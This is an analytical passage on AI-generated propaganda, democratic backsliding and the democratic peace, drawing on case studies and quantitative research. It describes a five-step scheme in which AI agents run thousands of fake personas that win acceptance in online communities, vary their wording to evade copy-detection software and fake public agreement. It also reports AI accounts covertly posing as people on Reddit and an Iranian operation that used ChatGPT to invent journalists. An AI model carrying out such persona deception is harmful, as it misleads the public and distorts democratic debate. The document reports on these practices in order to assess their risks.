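For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 practitioners in Taiwan and India and found uses of AI that differed from the anonymous forgery the word "deepfake" suggests. The Indian consultants, influencers and advertisers who made political content mostly wanted to persuade, and they often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. In Taiwan, fact-checkers and officials saw individual deceptions as part of a larger effort to make certain narratives look more common than they were. In both places, AI's main practical benefit was efficiency in translating material, turning text into video or audio, and getting past moderators.

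This open use of AI is common in American politics. Walker compares the cartoonish videos for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, to memes. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes the White House's digital team as setting the tone for Republicans with AI-made posts that promote Trump and attack his critics. The source of a post on an official account is already known, and detection tools add little when viewers already know that a video is artificial.

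Hungary's election of April 2026 was a test of what AI can do for an incumbent accused of democratic backsliding. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that scores countries' democracy from expert surveys, classed Hungary under Viktor Orbán as an electoral autocracy, a country whose multiparty elections are not free and fair enough to make it a democracy. Before the election, Orbán's party, Fidesz, campaigned with AI-made videos. One showed a little girl waiting for her father, and then showed him being executed in a war. Fidesz said the opposition would bring that fate on Hungarians.

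Fidesz also had the public broadcaster and much of the private press on its side, and it had tilted the rules in its own favor. Péter Magyar's Tisza party still won, and Orbán conceded after 16 years in power. The videos may have won Fidesz some votes, but they did not keep it in power, even though they should have worked in Hungary if AI persuasion works best where one party dominates the media.

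Foreign governments are more likely to hide their role. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. According to Ahmed, the operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them.

The number of stories does not show how many people read or believed them. But the method matters for the democratic peace because it exploits the trust that, according to Van Belle, citizens of one democracy place in another's press. They would have less reason for that trust if some of the bylines were fake.

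### Fake crowds

Seven invented reporters are few enough for people to manage. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, by Schroeder and colleagues, describes what could happen if AI agents ran thousands of personas with little supervision:

1. An operator sets a goal, and the system creates personas that each have a memory, a writing style and a plausible history.
2. The personas join online communities and talk about ordinary things until other members accept them.
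3. They start to push the chosen message, each in different words, so that software looking for copied text finds nothing.
4. The system tests many versions, sees which ones get a response and shifts its effort toward those.
5. Real members see what looks like independent agreement and adjust their own views, or stop voicing them.

The last step can work even if no single message is persuasive. People judge what is normal partly by what others around them seem to think, and a swarm falsifies that evidence. Simon and Altay's argument that falsehoods were never scarce is weaker here, because the swarm fakes popularity, and doing that convincingly used to be expensive.

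Schroeder and colleagues present the full sequence as an emerging danger, and the known cases contain only parts of it. The Iranian operation got its personas accepted, but OpenAI describes human operatives using a chatbot as a writing tool. University of Zurich researchers came closer to the second step by secretly running AI accounts in a Reddit debating forum. The accounts posed as people with invented life stories and posted more than a thousand comments before the forum's moderators told its members in 2025. The experiment showed that AI accounts could pass as people in a busy community for months, but it did not show that a large group of them working together could change what a country thinks.

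A swarm of fake accounts could also mislead other governments. If a rival judges a democracy's intentions by its public debate, thousands of fake nationalists demanding war would make the leader seem less able to back down than they really are. The leader might also mistake the fake demands for real public opinion.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7, India struck targets in Pakistan, and the two nuclear powers exchanged air, missile and drone attacks until a ceasefire on May 10.

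V-Dem classes both countries as electoral autocracies, a label that India's government rejects. On that classification, the fighting does not directly test whether peace between democracies is weakening, but it is useful evidence of how armed conflict affects public information when both states have elections, competitive media and huge online audiences.

The most prominent deepfake showed the Pakistani military's spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, apparently admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Its maker had added false audio to footage of an earlier press conference. The investigative group Bellingcat found that the video drew hundreds of thousands of views on X and that several Indian news outlets reported the admission as real. On the Pakistani side, the government's X account posted a clip from the video game *Arma 3* as combat footage. Days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign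 minister, Ishaq Dar, praised the air force in the Senate by citing a fake front page of London's *Daily Telegraph*.

Most of the false footage that fact-checkers exposed was not made with AI. People reposted old video from Gaza and Beirut, and passed off a plane crash in Philadelphia as an attack on Karachi. Some Indian television channels falsely announced, without relying on fake footage, that the navy had destroyed Karachi's port. The share of false footage made with AI could be somewhat higher than fact-checkers found, because a recycled clip is easier to trace than a good deepfake.

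No public account traces a decision to escalate to any of this material. India launched its first strikes in response to the killings at Pahalgam, and both militaries then responded to real attacks they could observe themselves. Dar, a senior minister, did repeat a fabrication in a public speech, but the fighting had stopped by then.

Ordinary censorship probably did more to limit what voters knew than AI fakes did. India did not publicly acknowledge losing aircraft until May 31, three weeks after the ceasefire. During the fighting it ordered X to block more than 8,000 accounts, including those of news organizations, and blocked the website of *The Wire*, an independent Indian outlet. The government could cite the falsehoods spreading online to justify the blocks, but the blocks also made it harder for Indians to find accurate reports of their country's losses. If AI adds to such falsehoods,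 it gives governments a better excuse to restrict the press, even when nobody believes the fakes.

False news of victories may have made it easier for both governments to stop fighting, because each could tell its citizens that it had won. But people who believe they are winning also have less reason to accept a ceasefire. After India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced the ceasefire, nationalist users abused him so heavily that he locked his X account.

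### The Iran war of 2026

The war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026 is not a clean test of the democratic peace either, because V-Dem counts the first two as democracies and Iran as an autocracy. It is relevant mainly because an elected government openly used AI to promote a war to its own citizens. The White House released scores of AI-made videos and memes inspired by video games, some of them hyping the war, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). If such material raised support for the fighting, it would weaken the restraint that Kant expected from citizens who bear a war's burdens, but the amount released is not evidence that it did.

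AI also gave politicians a new way to estimate what voters would do. Republican operatives were using MiroFish, a platform that forecasts public opinion with simulated people. They could use it to predict how an event would affect voters, and Axios gives the end of the Iran war as an example. Before making a threat, a leader with an accurate forecast would know how much support they would lose by backing down. A foreign government could run the same simulation, and would then depend less on newspapers and opposition parties in the leader's country to judge whether the threat was serious.

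## What data on states show about backsliding and conflict

Political scientists compare many states over many years to learn whether backsliding generally makes a country more dangerous to others, because a single election or war is not enough evidence. Most recent studies use V-Dem's measure of democracy.

### How many democracies are backsliding

According to *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), 44 countries were becoming less democratic at the end of 2025, up from 12 in 2005, while 18 were becoming more democratic. The 44 include autocracies that grew harsher. In the narrower sense, backsliding covers only the 28 that started as democracies, 15 of which have since become autocracies. Hungary is still on the list because the survey came out a month before Orbán's defeat.

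V-Dem's count of backsliding countries peaked at 50 in 2021, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so generative AI cannot have caused most of the rise. The small drop since then is only partly a sign of improvement, because Russia and Turkey left the list after settling into stable autocracy, and V-Dem often adds cases to past years once a decline becomes clear.

Governments on the list often restrict the sources of information voters rely on. Media censorship rose in 32 of the 44 countries, and Britain joined the list largely because freedom of expression and the media declined there. V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy. The US score for the legislature's power to check the president fell by a third in 2025, while its scores for elections held steady.

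These scores rest on experts' judgments, which could be biased. In 2024, Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked instead at facts that require little judgment, with data to about 2021. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as in the late 1990s, and leaders were not evading term limits more often. More journalists were in jail, though fewer were being killed. Little and Meng suspect that gloomy news coverage has made experts stricter. V-Dem's statistical model would not correct for that, because it assumes an expert's standards stay constant over time. Little and Meng accept that countries such as Hungary have backslid. In a later reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, they wrote that they had wanted to provoke a debate, not settle the global trend.

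In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether thinking about democracy worldwide affects how experts rate their own country. They asked half of a group of 334 V-Dem experts about global democracy first and the other half about their own country first. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), the first group rated the trend in their own country's democracy at 0.31 and the second at 0.35, a statistically insignificant difference. Thinking about global democracy first did lower experts' ratings of their country's restaurants, from 0.71 to 0.63.

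This result does not fully rule out bias among the experts. The margin of error on the democracy question is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on restaurants, and a single extra question is a weak substitute for years of bad news. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* is also somewhat reassuring, since it found that people who had coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than other participants in surveys about American democracy. Still, the indexes differ on the latest year. The Economist Intelligence Unit's global average rose slightly in 2025 after eight years of decline, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Democracy stabilizes globally after eight years of decline, EIU says*.

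### Do backsliding countries pick more quarrels?

*Democratic Backsliding and Foreign Policy* (Appel and Croco, 2024) is the most direct test of the second link. It uses directed dyads, which separate, for example, what the United States does to Russia from what Russia does to the United States. The data cover about 20,000 directed dyad-years from 2005 to 2018, nearly all with a democracy as the acting side.

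Appel and Croco count a democracy as backsliding if its score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index falls by at least 5% within three years. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would be enough. V-Dem lists a country only after a total fall of more than 0.1, so Appel and Croco's group includes much milder cases. Their outcome variable is the number of hostile acts per year, which software extracted from about 275 news sources. An accusation and an air strike each count as one event.

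Backsliding countries may differ from other democracies in many ways, so a simple comparison could mislead. Appel and Croco therefore fitted a model to the dyad-years without backsliding, used it to predict how each backslider would have behaved if it had not backslid, and subtracted the prediction from its actual behavior. On average, backsliders committed 6.59 more hostile acts a year toward each of the other states than predicted (*p* = .007). The average in the data is 12. In a separate model, democracies committed 6.27 fewer hostile acts than nondemocracies (*p* = .048).

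Taken at face value, a 5% decline in democracy raises hostility about as much as being a democracy lowers it. Perhaps leaders who are accumulating power behave worse than established autocrats. The estimates are also imprecise. With a *p*-value of .048, the true gap between democracies and other states could be anywhere from near zero to about 12 events.

Appel and Croco give three reasons why leaders who weaken democracy at home would provoke other countries. A foreign quarrel shows supporters that the leader will take dramatic action for them. It draws attention to foreign policy, where the executive has more power than the legislature. And if it grows into a crisis, it can rally the public and justify emergency powers. These leaders also risk less because they have already weakened the institutions that could punish them for failing. Appel and Croco's examples include Erdoğan's military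 interventions in Libya and Syria and Orbán's veto of a European aid package for Ukraine in 2022.

None of these reasons involves a misread threat. The result supports a link from backsliding to hostility, but does not support the audience-cost theory in particular. The result also held when Appel and Croco controlled for media restrictions, which suggests that censorship does not explain all the extra hostility.

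The finding holds under several other measures. Two indexes of constraints on the executive gave larger effects, of 9.3 and 9.01 events, and Little and Meng's index of objective indicators gave consistent results. The most important check for the democratic peace limits the targets to other democracies. Appel and Croco say in a footnote that its results are also consistent, but they give no figure there, so the effect between democracies could be smaller.

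More hostile acts do not necessarily bring a country closer to war. When Appel and Croco counted physical acts separately from verbal ones, backsliders did commit more of them, but the category includes everything from property damage to armed attack. Reporters may also pay more attention to a country once its democracy is in trouble, so the software could find more events even if the government's behavior had not changed. Because the data end in 2018, before generative AI, the study bears only on the second link, from backsliding to conflict.

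### Which part of democracy keeps the peace

If AI degrades voters' information but leaves elections, courts and legislatures intact, the risk of war depends on how much that information contributes to the democratic peace. *Reassessing the Democratic Peace* (Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell, 2018) compared five parts of democracy across 173 countries from 1900 to 2010. The outcome was the start of a fatal dispute, meaning a militarized interstate dispute in which at least one person died.

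For each part of democracy, they gave the stronger state in a dyad a score *x* and the weaker state a score *y*, and estimated

log odds of a fatal dispute = *a* + *b*₁*x* + *b*₂*y* + *b*₃*xy* + controls.

Raising the weaker state's score by one unit changes the log odds by *b*₂ + *b*₃*x*. In their results, *b*₂ is generally positive and *b*₃ is negative. Consistent with the democratic peace, a more democratic weaker state therefore faces more risk if its partner is autocratic (low *x*) and less if its partner is democratic (high *x*).

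All five parts showed this pattern when tested alone. They did much less equally well when they competed in one model.

| Part of democracy | Fit when tested alone (AIC, lower is better) | Effect when all five compete |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | 5945.7 | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Legislature's checks on the executive | 5917.9 | Borderline significant |
| Courts' checks on the executive | 5882.2 | Same direction, less certain |
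| Media freedom | 5876.4 | Loses most of its explanatory power |
| Civil society | 5854.5 | Keeps most of its effect |

On its own, media freedom predicts peace better than elections, legislatures or courts do, as one would expect from Van Belle's argument about trusted foreign news. But it adds little once the model includes the other parts of democracy. *Civil Society and the Democratic Peace* (Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell, 2020), a later article by the same researchers, again found that civil society (unions, charities, campaign groups and the like) was the strongest and most consistent predictor, and that it works best in combination with elections.

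The press may still matter. The five scores are so closely correlated (at 0.77 or higher in 2010) that their effects are hard to separate, and the model measures only direct effects. Campaign groups and legislators learn much of what they know from reporters. If a free press keeps the peace by informing them, the joint model will attribute that effect to their scores.

If civil society depends on public news, AI fakes would weaken it and, with it, the democratic peace. But unions, churches and legislative committees could still restrain a leader if they have good enough sources of their own, even when the rest of the public can't agree on which videos are real. Potter and Baum's work supports the first possibility, since an opposition that knows about a bluff still has to tell voters.

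Hegre and colleagues' results also make Little and Meng's evidence less reassuring about peace than about democracy. That evidence mostly concerns elections. A leader who leaves elections competitive but harasses campaign groups and ignores the legislature would look fairly harmless on Little and Meng's measures, while weakening the parts of democracy that seem to matter most for conflict.

Altman, Rojas-de-Galarreta and Urdinez (2018), in *An Interactive Model of the Democratic Peace*, calculated the average of two countries' V-Dem scores and the gap between them, for each pair of countries from 1900 to 2000. They did not divide democracy into parts or draw a line between democracies and other states. War was less likely when the average was high and more likely when the gap was wide. Each additional point on the average multiplied the odds of war by 0.958, and each additional point on the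 gap multiplied them by 1.030. Judging by the size of these ratios, a point is one hundredth of V-Dem's 0-to-1 scale.

If two countries both score 0.8 and one falls to 0.6, their average drops by 10 points and a 20-point gap opens between them, so the odds of war rise by a factor of about 2.8 (1.030²⁰ ÷ 0.958¹⁰). If both fall to 0.6, the average drops by 20 points but no gap opens, and the odds rise by a factor of about 2.4. The odds therefore rise slightly more when only one country backslides than when both do. Either way the risk stays small, because only about one dyad-year in a thousand in the data involved a war, and two countries at 0.8 start well below that rate.

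The model estimates probabilities, and there are exceptions. Among pairs of states that went to war, Poland and Lithuania in 1920 and Turkey and Cyprus in 1974 had the highest average levels of democracy. Altman and colleagues point out that, by one classification, Poland was the only liberal democracy among the four.

This model accounts for information only through freedom of expression, one of five components of the electoral democracy index. More importantly, V-Dem's media scores mostly measure how free the media are. The media freedom index that Hegre and colleagues used combines ratings of censorship, harassment of journalists, bias against the opposition, self-censorship, criticism of the government and the range of views on offer. None of these ratings measures whether citizens can tell a true report from a fake one. The historical statistics are therefore better evidence about governments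 silencing the press than about the public losing trust in it.

### Doubts about audience costs

The theory of audience costs is the one most exposed to AI and also one of the most disputed. Hegre and colleagues list three works that found little empirical support for it, by Snyder and Borghard (2011), Downes and Sechser (2012) and Trachtenberg (2012).

Defenders of the theory that voters punish bluffing can reply that the historical record would show few examples even if the theory were true, because leaders who expect punishment avoid threats they might have to abandon. Tomz's experiment avoids this problem by assigning the bluff at random, but only in a hypothetical crisis. The historical doubts therefore remain, and they weaken both the theory and the case against AI. If voters rarely punished bluffs when they trusted the news, AI can do little to reduce that accountability.

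Another problem is that autocrats may face audience costs too. Hegre and colleagues cite Weeks (2008), who showed that single-party regimes also behave in line with the signaling theory. Their leaders answer to a party elite that can punish an embarrassing retreat even if ordinary citizens never hear of it. Democracies would then have had a smaller advantage, but they could also lose it faster, because voters depend more on public media than senior party officials do. AI could reduce a democratic leader's audience costs while leaving a single-party leader's intact, which fits Morse and Pratt's expectation that democracies will suffer more.

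### Other explanations of the peace

Backsliding is less of a threat to peace if something other than democracy keeps democracies from fighting. According to one rival theory, the territorial peace, the cause is settled borders. Neighbors that dispute a border keep large armies and concentrate power in the executive, which makes it hard for democracy to develop. Once they settle the border, they have less to fight about and democracy is more likely. On this view, peace in Western Europe should survive considerable backsliding, because the borders would stay where they are. The capitalist peace is a similar theory based on markets and trade.

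The democratic peace has held up fairly well against rival explanations. Honegger, in *A Differentiated View on the Interplay Between Democratic and Territorial Peace Theory*, argues that it survives controls for settled borders as long as the measure of democracy includes civil society. Hegre and colleagues reported in 2020 that their main finding withstands controls for both the territorial and the capitalist peace. In an earlier review, *Democracy and Armed Conflict* (2014), Hegre found that the lower risk of conflict between democracies largely stood up to objections. Democracy Action Lab similarly described democracy in 2025 as a primary cause of peace between similarly democratic states.

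Similarity itself may help keep the peace, even between two autocracies. Altman and colleagues summarize a 2006 study by Bennett in which autocratic pairs were 35% less likely to have a conflict than mixed pairs, and democratic pairs 55% less likely. The difference was much larger for wars alone, which democratic pairs were 82% less likely to fight than autocratic pairs. Two democracies that both became autocracies would keep some of the benefit of being alike but lose much of their protection against war.

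### Does war cause backsliding?

Weak democracy and conflict could also be correlated because conflict weakens democracy. *War and Democratic Backsliding* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2026) compared countries that entered 135 armed conflicts since 1948 with countries that stayed out of conflict over the same years. Democracy scores fell by about 3% at the start of a conflict and were 13% below those of the comparison group ten years later. Censorship and purges of judges increased.

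But the damage came from civil wars, which made up 78% of the conflicts. Wars between states did not erode democracy. This makes reverse causation a smaller problem for research on the democratic peace, which concerns wars between states. It also casts some doubt on Appel and Croco's third reason. If leaders provoke foreign countries to gain emergency powers, wars between states should strengthen the executive, and on average they seem not to.

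Benmelech and Monteiro's data are also evidence against the second link. Countries that entered a conflict had not been backsliding beforehand, and if anything their democracy scores had been improving slightly. This conflicts less with Appel and Croco than it might seem, because Benmelech and Monteiro count only conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths a year, and most of those are internal. A leader could insult neighbors and send drones over a border for years without appearing in their data. Backsliding may therefore cause disputes that rarely grow into war.

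### Fewer democracies, or a weaker peace?

*Democratization and international conflict during and after the third wave* (2026), published in the journal *Democratization*, argues that the democratic peace will outlast the current decline in democracy. It concludes that the decline will not destroy the peace everywhere, just as the spread of democracy after the 1970s did not bring peace everywhere.

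The democratic peace plausibly still holds between countries that remain democratic, but there are now fewer pairs of democracies. V-Dem counts 87 democracies, which form 3,741 possible pairs (87 × 86 ÷ 2). If the 15 backsliders that became autocracies had stayed democratic, there would be 102 democracies and 5,151 pairs. Their shift to autocracy has therefore removed about 27% of the pairs that the democratic peace would otherwise cover, even if the remaining democracies treat one another as they did before.

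Most of the lost pairs had little to fight about. Serbia and Uruguay, for example, are unlikely to go to war under any form of government. The loss matters more for neighbors with real disputes, such as the United States and Mexico. V-Dem has classed Mexico as an electoral autocracy since 2024, though it considers the case borderline.
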